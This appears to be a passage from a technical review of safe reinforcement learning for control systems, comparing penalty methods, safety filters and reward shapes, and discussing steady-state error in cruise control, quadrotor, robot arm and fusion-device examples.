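### Penalties compared with constrained algorithms

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) measures these trade-offs in simulated tasks where robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Ray and colleagues used 18 of the tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They tested PPO and its forerunner TRPO, each with and without a multiplier, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty coefficient from scratch at every update. The table gives averages relative to PPO trained without information about unsafe steps.

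| Algorithm | Return | Cost above the limit | Cost rate over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, costs ignored | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier brought the cost close to the limit, while CPO stayed well above it, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. However, the multiplier also eliminated most of the return. With a four-legged robot, PPO with a multiplier met the limit almost exactly but had a relative return of zero, so it had not learned the task. Training was also far from safe, since even a run that kept exactly to the limit throughout would contain 250,000 unsafe steps in the 10 million used for the simpler robots.

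Massiani and colleagues cite this benchmark as a case where penalty methods outperform constrained algorithms such as CPO. That is correct if an adaptive multiplier counts as a penalty, but Ray and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty.

*Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) provides better evidence for fixed penalties. A simulated quadrotor trained to fly a figure of eight learned to follow the path using PPO with a fixed penalty of 0.01, 0.1 or 1 per violation, but not with larger penalties or with CPO. The limits cut off the outer 5% of the path, so accurate tracking conflicted with safety. Even with the best penalty, 67% of training steps violated a limit.

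A large fixed penalty did much worse than a Lagrangian penalty or no penalty in *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025). Simulated agents, all trained with PPO, had to collect data and then reach assigned end points. They needed 18 steps on average with the Lagrangian penalty and 28 without any penalty for missing the end points. With a large fixed penalty for unsuccessful runs, the average was 106 steps, counting each failed run as the maximum time. *CSPO* (2026) gives a likely reason: large penalty coefficients increase the variance of the gradient and can make the policy overly cautious.

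A multiplier reduces tuning. With a fixed penalty, an engineer may have to train the policy many times to find a suitable weight, while the Lagrangian method can reach the target in one run. *Position* measured the method's overhead at about 5% per run in one supervised-learning setting and under 2% in another. In one of its experiments, the Lagrangian method reached 84% accuracy at the required constraint level, while the closest fixed penalty that met the constraint reached 74%. These networks don't control anything, but the tuning problem is the same. However, neither approach checks individual commands before the car carries them out, which is a weakness when the car must never come too close.

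### A safety filter for the car

A safety filter uses a model to predict whether a command would lead to a constraint violation, now or later. If so, the filter applies the closest command that would not.

Many filters use a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The filter limits how fast this function may fall, and the limit tightens as the function approaches zero. For the car, the gap error e can serve as the barrier function. Ignoring the 0.4 s actuator lag, suppose that e may shrink no faster than 0.5·e per second. Since e changes at a rate of relative speed − h·a, this requires

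a ≤ (relative speed + 0.5·e) / h

If the car always obeys this rule, its gap error can shrink by at most half every 1.4 seconds, so it approaches the safe distance but never crosses it.

With e = 2 m, a relative speed of −3 m/s and h = 1 s, the limit is −2 m/s². If the policy commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter brakes at 2 m/s² instead. If the policy already brakes at 2.5 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

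At a relative speed of −5 m/s, the limit becomes −4 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 3 m/s² of deceleration. No available command satisfies the condition, so the guarantee no longer holds. As with the viability kernel for crashes, the engineer has to define a smaller safe set in which a permissible command always exists.

For a lead car at constant speed, this set has a simple formula. Let w be the closing speed. Under full braking, the safe distance shrinks by 3 metres per second, so the gap error falls only while w is above 3 m/s. By then it has lost (w − 3)²/6 metres. The smaller safe set therefore requires

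m = e − (w − 3)²/6 ≥ 0 when w > 3, and e ≥ 0 otherwise

Applying the same rule to the margin m, so that it shrinks no faster than 0.5·m per second, gives

a ≤ −3 + 1.5·m/w when w > 3

This never requires more than full braking as long as m is not negative. For e = 2 m and w = 5 m/s, m is 1.33 m and the limit is −2.6 m/s². The car could still stay outside the safe distance, even though the original condition had no solution. With e = 0.5 m at the same closing speed, even full braking leaves the car 17 cm inside the safe distance. If the lead car may brake at up to 1.5 m/s², the reserve doubles to (w − 3)²/3.

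### Filters in cruise control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) computed such a set numerically for a simulated car. The car had to keep a time headway between 1 and 2 seconds and could accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s². The model treated the lead car's acceleration, up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, as a disturbance.

The computation starts with the states that violate the specification. Each round adds every state from which, whatever the controlled car does, some permitted movement of the lead car leads to a state already in the collection. After enough rounds, the states left out form the safe set. Li and colleagues approximated this set with ten rounds of 0.5 s each, looking 5 seconds ahead. During driving, the governor finds the closest command that keeps the next state in the safe set for every permitted disturbance, which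 took about 30 ms per step.

Li and colleagues observed no violations in 20 training runs with the governor or in the tests afterwards. Without the governor, the same algorithm violated the limits often at the start of training and occasionally after it. However, this baseline is weak because its reward measured only the deviation from a headway of 1.5 seconds and had no term for violations. Training also started from a controller that aimed for 2.5 seconds, so many of the early violations came from driving too far behind. The experiment supports the governor's guarantee but doesn't show how a well-chosen penalty would have performed.

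Hailemichael, Ayalew and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control*, included a penalty in their comparison. Their controller chose the torque and gear of a simulated truck weighing 5 to 10 tonnes, with a reward for close following and low fuel consumption. Torque changes the truck's acceleration, which affects the gap only through the speed, so their barrier condition has to include the relative speed as well as the gap. It limits the truck's acceleration to

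a ≤ lead acceleration + 0.2·(gap − minimum gap) + 5·(relative speed)

These gains are cautious. A truck 100 metres beyond the minimum gap may close at only about 4 m/s before the filter intervenes.

The formula does not account for the brakes' limits, so Hailemichael and colleagues check the gains in advance. They simulate the heaviest truck at top speed on the steepest descent while the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as possible. If the gap falls below the minimum, they change the gains and repeat the simulation.

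With the filter, the truck never came closer than the minimum gap during training. The penalised controller received −1 for driving too close and −10 for a crash. Hailemichael and colleagues report that it took unsafe actions less often as training went on, but they give no count, so the size of the filter's safety advantage is unknown. After training, the two controllers drove almost identically. On the highway, the filtered truck achieved 9.30 miles per gallon with an average gap of 74 metres, and the penalised truck 9.31 with 73 metres. A conventional controller achieved 8.6 miles per gallon, so the improvement of about 8% comes from learning and not from the filter.

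### Policies that rely on their filter

A policy trained behind a filter may never learn to drive safely without it. In the example with a limit of −2 m/s², the filter turns commands of +2, 0 and −1 m/s² into the same braking. All three lead to the same next state and reward, so training does not favour the safest one. If the engineer later removes the filter, the car may accelerate towards the lead car.

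Penalizing corrections restores the difference. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues subtract from the reward a weight times the squared difference between the proposed command and the applied one. With a weight of 1, the penalty in the example is 16 for proposing +2, 4 for proposing 0, and zero for proposing −2. Unlike a penalty for violations, this one need not compete with the task, because the policy can avoid it by proposing exactly what the filter would have applied.

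The filter plans ahead at every step to confirm that the quadrotor can still reach a known safe region. The next table shows results for the simulated figure of eight, where perfect tracking earns a reward of 250. "Filter in training" also means that each episode started from a state the filter could keep safe.

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Training steps in violation |
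|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 82.8% |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 67.0% |
| Filter in training, correction weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.23% |
| Filter in training, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% |
| Filter in training, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% |
| Filter in training, correction weight 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.22% |

With small weights, the policies collapsed without the filter. Hailemichael and colleagues expect a learned controller to stop proposing unsafe actions as training progresses, but these results suggest that it may need a penalty to do so. A weight of 10 prevented the collapse but lowered the return by about 3 points. The filter was still necessary, because every policy violated the limits without it, although larger weights reduced the number of violations. With the filter, no policy violated the limits in the tests.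 The few violations during training occurred because the filter used soft limits to ensure that its calculation always had a solution.

In the table, a policy trained with a penalty of 0.1 and given a filter only afterwards scored 210, against 214 for the best policy trained with the filter. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about 14. A policy trained with neither the penalty nor the filter scored 200 and commanded the rotors much more erratically, because it kept pushing against the limits that the filter enforced. Training with the filter took about five times as long per step in this simulation, but the policies needed fewer steps to learn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Filter for Multicopter Collision-Free Tracking under disturbances* (2024) recommends adding the filter afterwards when training time matters most, and using it throughout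 when training itself must be safe.

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues then flew a real Crazyflie, a small quadrotor, with policies trained in simulation. The maximum return was 375. Policies trained without a filter or penalty scored 264, those trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 312, and those trained with the filter and a correction weight of 1 scored 316. The penalised policy also gave the smoothest commands. On real hardware, a simple penalty combined with a filter at deployment performed nearly as well as training with the filter.

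The flights also show a weakness in the filter's strict guarantee, which holds only while the difference between the filter's model and the real machine stays within an assumed bound. The largest difference measured was 0.127, but many of the measurements were outliers, so Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the bound at 0.052, the mean plus three standard deviations. A larger bound would have covered the outliers but made the filter more restrictive.

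### A reward built from a safety function

Cao, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-Regulated Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the model to design the reward rather than to build a filter. Their method, Phy-DRL, adds the learned policy's command to that of a fixed linear controller based on an approximate model.

The reward uses a quadratic safety function V(s) = sᵀPs, where s is the deviation from the target state and P is a matrix. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid, the safety envelope, which has to fit inside the specified limits. An optimisation before training chooses P and the linear controller together. It makes the envelope as large as possible while ensuring that, according to the linear model, V falls to at most α times its present value in each step, for some α below 1. The safety part of the reward is then

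r = (V predicted by the linear model for the next step) − (V actually reached)

This term is positive when the machine ends up deeper inside the envelope than the model predicts it would under the linear controller alone. An optional second term covers goals such as low energy use.

If the machine is inside the envelope, the predicted V is at most α. If r is also at least α − 1, the V actually reached is at most α + (1 − α) = 1, so the machine is guaranteed to remain inside. With α = 0.9, V can be up to 0.1 higher than predicted at each step without the machine leaving the envelope.

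The condition on r has to hold at every step, but training only encourages this, and a high return doesn't prove it. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that checking the condition would require tests covering the whole envelope, which isn't practical. They also note that if the linear model is too inaccurate, there may be no policy that keeps the machine inside the envelope.

In a simulated cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, Phy-DRL kept the system inside the envelope, although the linear controller alone did not guarantee safety. A purely learned controller with a similar reward, the decrease in V from one step to the next, was safe from far fewer starting states. The two controllers differ in both their reward and the presence of the linear controller, so the comparison can't show how much the reward contributes. In all four tests with a quadruped robot on snowy or wet ground,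 Phy-DRL stayed within the specified limits, but it stayed within the smaller envelope only in the two tests with slower target speeds. The purely learned controller broke the limits in all four tests, despite training for ten times as many steps.

For the car, Phy-DRL would need a set-point beyond the safe distance, as the early-starting penalty did, but for a different reason. Its envelope is an ellipsoid surrounding the target state, so it cannot fit inside e ≥ 0 if the target is e = 0. The size of the margin between the set-point and the safe distance would limit how much the gap could vary.

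## Penalising tracking error and the steady-state error that remains

A set-point beyond the safe distance protects the car only if the car settles there. Wang and colleagues trained a controller with DDPG on the car's quadratic reward, and it settled 27 centimetres away from its set-point. Such a steady-state error can have three causes. The reward may be higher when the controller leaves some error and uses less control effort, the penalty may be too weak near the set-point for training to remove a small error, or discounting may limit the total penalty for a permanent error.

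### Trading accuracy for control effort

Many machines need a constant command to stay at their target. For example, an arm holding a load out to the side needs a steady motor torque. If the reward penalises the command as well as the error, a slightly wrong position that needs less torque can receive a higher reward than the correct one.

A static plant shows this in its simplest form. Its output y is always g times the command u, and the set-point is r. With squared terms, the cost per step is

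q·(r − y)² + p·u²

Substituting y = g·u and setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives

−2·q·g·(r − g·u) + 2·p·u = 0, so u = q·g·r / (p + q·g²)

and the remaining error is

r − y = r·p / (p + q·g²)

For r = q = g = 1 and p = 0.1, the error is 0.091, so the output stops 9% short of the set-point. More training can't reduce this error because the behaviour is already optimal under that cost. Cutting p to 0.01 reduces the error to 0.0099, but only p = 0 removes it. The error also depends on the plant. With p = 0.1, reducing g from 1 to 0.5 raises the error to 0.286, about three times as large.

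With absolute values, the cost is

q·|r − y| + p·|u|

While the output is below the set-point, each additional unit of command lowers the first term by q·g and raises the second by p. If q·g exceeds p, raising the command reduces the sum of the two terms until the output reaches the set-point. Beyond that point both terms increase, so the best error is exactly zero. If q·g is smaller than p, any command increases the sum, so the best command is zero and the output stays at zero.

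The two kinds of term can also be mixed. The table uses the same numbers as before.

| Error term | Effort term | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | Squared | 0.091 |
| Squared | Absolute | 0.05 |
| Absolute | Squared | 0 |
| Absolute | Absolute | 0 |

The error term therefore matters more than the effort term. A squared error, like the quadratic penalty for breaking the safe distance, has zero slope at zero error, so the reward is still highest with some error left, whatever finite weight the term has. An absolute error has the same slope all the way to the set-point.

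Engineers can also avoid the trade-off by penalising changes in the command instead of its size, so that a constant command incurs no penalty. This may be why the voltage-variation penalty of Schäfer and colleagues barely affected their helicopter's pitch error. Engineers can also measure the command relative to the value that holds the system at its target. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) defines a motor command of zero as the rotor speed that supports the quadrotor's weight, which must therefore be known. Hovering would then incur no penalty even if the reward penalised the command's size.

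Their reward penalises only changes between consecutive commands, yet they warn that too large a weight on this penalty, combined with the limits on angular velocity, causes large steady-state errors. The static formula can't account for these errors. A strong penalty may outweigh the reward gained by making the corrections that would bring the quadrotor to its target.

Once the car in the running example has settled behind a lead car at constant speed, it needs no acceleration to stay at its set-point. The command and jerk terms are both zero there, so there is no effort trade-off, and the steady-state error of 27 centimetres must have another cause.

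### A penalty that is nearly flat at the target

In the car's quadratic reward, the penalty for a constant gap error of 0.3 metres is ⅓·(0.3/15)², or about 0.00013 per step. With an absolute value in place of the square, the penalty is ⅓·(0.3/15), or about 0.0067, fifty times as large. The ratio is 15 metres divided by the error, so for an error of 3 centimetres it is 500.

Wang and colleagues trained the car with both rewards. They also used a numerical optimiser to find the best trajectory under each, which can separate faults in the reward from faults in the learning.

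| Reward | Method | Final gap error | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Optimiser | 0.00000045 m | −9.12 |
| Quadratic | DDPG | 0.27 m | −9.24 |
| Absolute | Optimiser | 0.0000000011 m | −19.79 |
| Absolute | DDPG | 0.0029 m | −20.30 |

The optimiser left almost no error under the quadratic reward, so this reward ranks accurate behaviour highest. DDPG did not find that behaviour, but its total was only 1.3% worse. An episode lasted 600 steps, and Wang and colleagues treat the car as settled from step 125. Over the remaining 475 steps, an error of 27 centimetres adds about 0.05 to the penalty, roughly half a percent of the total. Under the absolute reward, the same error would have added 2.9, or 14%.

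Under the absolute reward, DDPG's total reward fell 2.6% short of the optimum, twice the relative shortfall under the quadratic reward, but its final error was 93 times smaller. The absolute reward seems to have shifted DDPG's suboptimal control from the settled phase to the transient, where the car's acceleration changed more abruptly.

### The limited cost of a permanent error

Discounting weakens the incentive further. With γ = 0.99, the total penalty for a permanent error equals that of only 100 undiscounted steps. For a 0.3-metre error under the quadratic reward, that total is 0.013, while a single step of full braking carries a penalty of 0.75. Without discounting, the same error would add up to a penalty of 4.8 over an hour of driving.

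The steady-state penalty is even smaller when discounted to the start of a manoeuvre. If the car takes 12.5 seconds to settle, the factor γ¹²⁵ reduces the penalty from 0.013 to about 0.004. A policy that leaves a steady-state error therefore earns a higher return than one that settles accurately if it lowers the transient penalty by slightly more than 0.004.

The best policy still removes the error, because the car can correct it after settling. Closing 0.3 metres over 8 seconds takes accelerations below 0.02 m/s². This correction adds about 0.006 to the penalty, including the gap error that remains while the car closes the distance, whereas leaving the error in place adds 0.013. But the gain is only about 0.007 in an episode whose total penalty is around 9, so the critic would have to be accurate to better than a tenth of a percent to detect it. In this example, discounting makes an already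 weak incentive even harder to learn from, but it doesn't create the error.

### The robot arm experiment

In *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, Engel and Babuška (2014) traced steady-state error to the form of the reward. They simulated a one-joint arm, 4.2 centimetres long, with a 55-gram payload at its end. The arm started hanging straight down, and the controller had to bring it to the horizontal by setting the motor voltage between −10 and 10 volts every 0.02 seconds. For each reward, they ran 50 experiments of 200 trials, and each trial lasted 100 steps, or 2 seconds.

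The motor needs about 4 volts to hold the arm horizontal. They therefore left out any penalty on effort, to rule out a trade-off between effort and accuracy. The quadratic reward was

r = −[ 5·(angle error)² + 0.1·(angular velocity)² ]

The arm learned to swing quickly towards the horizontal but came to rest at the wrong angle, with a mean error of 0.1416 radians (about 8 degrees) over the last 25 steps. The penalty for this error is 0.1 per step, so a whole trial spent 8 degrees off target is penalised only as much as a single step at 10 radians per second.

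To explain the result, Engel and Babuška compared the cumulative rewards of two policies, one with a large final error and one with almost none. Without discounting, the inaccurate policy had the higher total for nearly the whole trial because it slowed the arm earlier and incurred less velocity penalty. Its final error kept adding to its penalty, but the accurate policy's total would have become higher only after step 100, when the trial was already over. With discounting, the accurate policy's total would never have become higher, even in a longer trial. Engel and Babuška conclude that discounting and squaring the error, which gives large errors heavy weight, together provide too little incentive for a response that is both fast and accurate.

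This comparison shows that one inaccurate policy can earn more reward than one accurate policy, but not that the best policy is inaccurate. Suppose the arm has stopped δ radians from the horizontal. By a rough calculation, closing the distance over 12 steps incurs a total penalty of about 38·δ², including the penalties for velocity and for the error remaining along the way. Staying put incurs a penalty of 5·δ²/(1 − γ), which is 100·δ² for γ = 0.95. Correcting the error is better for any γ above about 0.87. The paper's parameter table does not list γ, but unless it was unusually low, an accurate policy would have earned the most reward and the learner failed to find it, as in the car experiment.

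Engel and Babuška then replaced the squares with absolute values in one version and square roots in another, keeping the weights of 5 and 0.1. To show how this changed the incentives, they calculated how the discounted cost of one recorded arm movement accumulated under each form. The first ten steps, when the arm was still far from its target, made up over 90% of the quadratic cost but only about 40% of the square-root cost.

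| Form of the terms | Share of cost in the first ten steps | Mean final error (radians) | Learning: rise time | Learning: settling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | over 90% | 0.1416 | 20 s | 136 s |
| Absolute | about 60% | 0.0452 | 60 s | 142 s |
| Square root | about 40% | 0.2492 | unstable | unstable |

Learning times are in seconds of arm movement. The rise time is the time taken to go from 10% to 90% of the final improvement, and the settling time is the time taken to stay within 5% of the final level. The absolute reward cut the final error by two thirds and took only slightly longer to settle, although early progress was three times slower.

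The square-root reward puts the most weight on small errors, but it gave the worst average. Some experiments with it ended with a negligible error, and others with persistent oscillations or a large offset. Engel and Babuška leave the reason open. One possible cause is the reward's slope, which steepens without limit as the error approaches zero and changes sign when the arm crosses the target. Tiny movements around the target could then cause large and contradictory updates to the policy.

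The experiment covers only one plant, an arm with two state variables. The learner also predates today's deep methods. It learned a model of the arm alongside the policy and the critic, and it represented all three with local linear functions fitted to stored samples rather than with neural networks.

The comparison is also confounded, because the velocity term changed form along with the error term. The quadratic reward penalises one step at 10 radians per second as much as 100 steps at the final error of 0.1416 radians, while the absolute reward penalises it as much as 1.4 such steps. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a lower relative penalty on fast movement, which a quadratic reward with a smaller velocity weight could also provide. Engel and Babuška argue against adjusting the weights, because the right values are unknown in advance and too small a velocity weight slows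 learning, but they report no experiment with different weights.

### Replications with deep reinforcement learning

The car experiment is the closest replication with neural networks. The absolute reward reduced the final error by a factor of 93, compared with 3 for the arm. Wang and colleagues also simulated a car moving into a lane 4 metres to the side. The car ended 23 millimetres from the centre of the lane with the quadratic reward and 0.055 millimetres from it with the absolute one. Both tasks were simulated without disturbances, and the published results give one value per reward, with no spread between training runs. As in the arm experiment, every term of the reward changed form at once.

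The square root has also worked better with a deep method. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, used it to train DDPG controllers for an electric motor and for an inverter supplying a small power grid. They trained 550 controllers for each task, each from different random initial weights, and learning progressed steadily on average. Their reward had no velocity term, and they had tried over 12,000 settings of the training algorithm beforehand, so several differences from the arm experiment could explain the stability.

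But the square root did not remove the steady-state error. In the motor task, the best of the 550 controllers had an average steady-state reward of −0.1236, while a conventional controller with integral action, which responds to accumulated error, reached −0.0002. If the error is constant and equal in both controlled currents, −0.1236 corresponds to an error of about 1.5% of the current limit. In the grid task, the average rewards were −0.0528 for DDPG and −0.0276 for the conventional controller, which correspond to errors of about 0.28% and 0.08% of the voltage limit.

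The conventional controllers scored higher than DDPG on the reward it was trained to maximise, so the reward did not favour the steady-state error. Weber and colleagues attribute the error to the approximate policy and the finite training time, and conclude that reward design alone can't solve the problem. They did not train controllers on rewards that used squared or absolute errors, so their results don't show whether the square root helped.

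Some software lets the user choose how the reward penalises tracking error. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) offers absolute and squared errors. It also offers both with a constant of 1 added, because some algorithms learn differently from positive and negative rewards. If episodes can end early, the constant also rewards the controller for keeping the episode going.

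### Bounded error terms

Squared and absolute errors have no upper limit, so a policy that performs badly early in training can produce very large penalties. Many engineers instead use a term that stays between 0 and 1. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) bounds its reward this way, citing earlier evidence that bounded rewards make training numerically more stable.

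The next table compares such terms for the car, where e is the size of the gap error in metres. The unbounded penalties are scaled to equal 1 at an error of 15 metres, and the bounded ones have a width of 2 metres. Each column shows how much the penalty falls when the car reduces its error.

| Penalty | From 0.3 m to 0 | From 5 m to 4 m | From 15 m to 14 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: (e/15)² | 0.0004 | 0.040 | 0.13 |
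| Absolute: e/15 | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Square root: √(e/15) | 0.14 | 0.061 | 0.034 |
| Exponential: 1 − exp(−e/2) | 0.14 | 0.053 | 0.0004 |
| Hyperbolic tangent: tanh(e/2) | 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.000001 |
| Gaussian: 1 − exp(−(e/2)²) | 0.022 | 0.016 | practically 0 |

With the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent, removing the last 30 centimetres of error increases the reward about 350 times as much as with the square. But a car 15 metres off target then gains almost no reward by moving a metre closer, so a learner that starts there has little to guide it.

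Papers often also call the Gaussian an exponential, as with the depth penalty for driving too close. But like a square, it has zero slope at the target. It outperforms the square near the target in the table only because it is much narrower.

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) uses a reward of the form exp(−k·|error|), with k = 0.37 for position, 5 for attitude and 1 for rotation rates. The stated aim is to keep errors within certain bounds without punishing small deviations. But this reward falls most steeply near zero error, so it does punish small deviations. A Gaussian, which is flat at zero error, would tolerate them better.

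For the DIII-D fusion device, *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) converts the distance Δ between the actual and the desired plasma shape, in centimetres, into a reward of

2 / (1 + 19^(Δ/8))

The reward function is equivalent to 1 − tanh(0.184·Δ), where Δ is the distance in centimetres. The reward is 1 for a perfect match, 0.82 at 1 centimetre and 0.1 at 8 centimetres. An episode ends if the distance exceeds 16 centimetres, where the reward is 0.006. This keeps the learner from spending much time where the reward is almost flat.

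Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, use a similar curve for another fusion device, TCV. The designer chooses a "good" and a "bad" error level, and any error at or below the good level receives the full reward. If the good level is above zero, the reward has a dead zone in which even a permanent error is not penalised. The DIII-D reward avoids this by setting the good level to zero. Tracey and colleagues adjusted the reward to make the plasma shape more accurate and report improvements of up to 65% in simulation. To address the lasting bias in the plasma current, they instead gave the policy the accumulated error as an additional input.

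A simpler way to bound a term is to clip it, holding it constant outside a chosen range. *CLF-RL* (2025) compares clipping with the hyperbolic tangent in a term that rewards a steady decrease in tracking error. The hyperbolic tangent changes smoothly but can dominate the total reward if its weight is badly chosen. The clipped term is less sensitive to its weight but needs careful scaling, because it gives the learner no guidance outside its range.

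### Combining a wide and a narrow term

A wide reward term guides the controller when it is far from the target, while a narrow one makes small errors reduce the reward more. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025) moved gradually from wide to narrow. They trained a simulated quadrotor with PPO to keep the end of a fixed arm on a target, using a position reward of exp(−distance/δ). They started with δ = 0.8 metres and halved it every 50 million steps until it reached 0.1 metres. The final reward is eight times steeper than the first at the target but about 800 times flatter 1 metre away, so a policy trained with it from the start would have had little guidance at that distance. *Leveling the Playing Field* describes the gradual narrowing as key to fast flight without a large steady-state error.

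They also used an automatic search to tune the eight gains of a classical controller on the same reward. This controller settled closer to the target than the learned policy, but the learned policy did better in the transient. As with the car and the motor, deep reinforcement learning did not find the more accurate controller that was possible under the same reward.

The two widths can also be present from the beginning. For horizontal position, Lagos Suarez and colleagues add two Gaussians of the distance d to the target:

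0.6·exp(−0.5·d²) + 0.4·exp(−20·d²)

The wide Gaussian is steepest 1 metre from the target and the narrow one at 16 centimetres. At an error of 2 centimetres, the summed reward falls about 0.0033 below its maximum, around 17 times as much as a single wide Gaussian of the same height would. For a slow inspection flight that needs more precision, coefficients of 4 and 150 replace 0.5 and 20, which increases the drop at 2 centimetres to 0.024. Three policies with different speeds all stayed within the required 2% steady-state error in tests of 100 simulated flights from random starting positions. The policies differed in several reward terms and termination limits, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the narrow Gaussian.

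*HOFLON* (2025) keeps a squared error and adds a narrow bonus. In a simulated paper machine that has to switch from one grade of paper to another, E is the sum of three squared errors, and the tracking part of the reward is proportional to

−E + exp(−E / 0.01)

Far from the target, the bonus is close to zero, but the squared-error penalty still rewards moving closer. Near the target, the bonus falls by about 100·E, where E is the squared error, so the total penalty for a small error is about 101 times what the squared term alone would give. Both terms still have zero slope at the target, but the region where the reward is nearly flat is much smaller.

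### When several errors compete

When a controller tracks several quantities, a reward term that is steep near the target and flat far away can lead it to neglect one of them. Suppose that two errors always add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other. With squared errors, the total penalty is 0.5 for an even split and 1 for eliminating one error, so the even split is better. With absolute values, the penalty is 1 in both cases. With square roots, it is 1.41 for the even split and 1 for eliminating one error, so the best policy neglects one quantity entirely. Exponential and hyperbolic tangent terms also favour eliminating one error over an even split.

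Both fusion controllers counter this by combining their reward components in a weighted average that gives the lowest component most of the weight. With the DIII-D setting, components of 1 and 0.1 combine to 0.11, whereas a plain average would give 0.55. The policy therefore gains little by perfecting one part of the plasma shape while neglecting another.

Multiplying the components has a similar effect. *Reinforcement learning for efficient and robust multi-setpoint and multi-trajectory tracking in bioprocesses* (Espinel-Ríos, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) simulates a bioreactor in which the policy uses coloured light to control the growth of each of two strains of bacteria. The reward is the product of one term per strain, β/(β + e²), where e is the difference between the actual and the desired concentration. The paper compares twelve versions of this reward with a sum of squared errors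 for four pairs of set-points. The sum of squared errors consistently ranked among the worst on a score that combined tracking error with the speed and stability of learning, although versions that rewarded only the final state sometimes did worse.

The steepness of the reward at the target probably does not explain this advantage. The best versions had β = 9 or 27, so a term falls to half its maximum at an error of 3 or 5.2 grams per litre, while the set-points were between 1 and 6. For small errors, β/(β + e²) is approximately 1 − e²/β, which is flat at the target, just as a squared-error penalty is. The bounded terms and the multiplication may each have helped, but the experiment introduced them together. Espinel-Ríos and colleagues also averaged the tracking error over the whole run, including the transient, so their ranking is weak evidence about steady-state error.

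## Removing steady-state error with accumulated error

Classical controllers remove steady-state error by adding up the error over time and using the sum to adjust the command, a method called integral action. Several groups have applied this idea to learned controllers by putting the accumulated error in the reward, the policy's observations, its output, or the set-point it receives. The reward affects a controller only during training, whereas a sum in any of the other places still affects the command after deployment.

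### How integral action works

A proportional controller sets its command in proportion to the present error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a mobile robot that needs a constant drive force to balance gravity as it climbs a slope. A proportional controller produces that force only while there is an error, so the robot climbs below its set speed. If the slope requires 10 newtons and the controller produces 50 newtons for every metre per second of error, the robot settles at 0.2 m/s below its set speed. A higher gain reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it.

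Integral action adds a second term:

u = K_P·e + K_I·(sum of e over time)

While the robot is too slow, the sum grows and so does the force. The robot's speed can settle only once the sum stops changing, which requires an error of zero. The sum then stays at the value that supplies the 10 newtons. The controller needs no information about the slope, because on a steeper one the sum settles at a higher value.

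When an actuator reaches its limit, the error persists and the sum keeps growing, although a larger command has no effect. Suppose the car accelerates as hard as it can for 10 seconds while 5 metres too far back. The sum grows by 50 metre-seconds, and the car would have to spend 25 seconds 2 metres too close to cancel this. Engineers call this windup, and they prevent it by reducing or freezing the sum while the actuator is at its limit.

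### Why a policy without memory can't integrate

A feed-forward network computes its command from the current observation alone, so the same observation always produces the same command. When the car has settled at its set-point, its policy observes zero gap error, relative speed and acceleration, whatever the slope of the road. The right command is then zero on a flat road, but −0.2 m/s² on a 2% downhill slope, where gravity adds about 0.2 m/s². No feed-forward policy with these observations can hold the set-point on both roads. If the command is zero at the set-point and changes near it by 0.2 m/s² per metre of gap error, the car on the slope settles 1 metre inside the safe distance.

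A slope sensor would solve this particular problem. A more general remedy is to let the policy observe its own previous command, because it could then learn the rule

new command = previous command + K·e

This is integral action in incremental form, but the network has to copy the previous command very precisely. If it passes on only 98% of that command and K is 0.02, the car on the slope keeps a steady-state error of 20 centimetres.

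A recurrent network, which keeps a memory between steps, could also learn to integrate the error. Tracey and colleagues warn that such networks are more likely to overfit to the simulator, and Weber and colleagues consider them hardly compatible with current learning algorithms. Both groups therefore sum the error outside the network.

### Accumulated error in the reward

Wang and colleagues left the network as it was and changed only the reward. To the car's quadratic reward they added the penalty

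ω·(c / 60 m)²

where c is the accumulated gap error. Adding up the error from the start of the episode made training very slow, and it sometimes failed to converge. They therefore tried two rules that give little or no weight to the transient:

- In the first rule, c is zero until step 125, when the car has roughly settled. From then on, it is the sum of |e| over all steps since step 125. The weight ω is 0.1.
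- In the second rule, c is the sum of κ(t)·|e| over all steps since the start, with κ(t) = 1 / (1 + 0.1·exp(T/2 − t)), where T is the episode length of 600 steps. The weight ω is 0.05.

The second rule is meant for tasks where the settling time is unknown. If t counts steps, as the description suggests, κ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 within about four steps, close to step 298. The rule then works almost the same as the first rule with its threshold at the halfway point, so the designer still has to know that the system settles before then.

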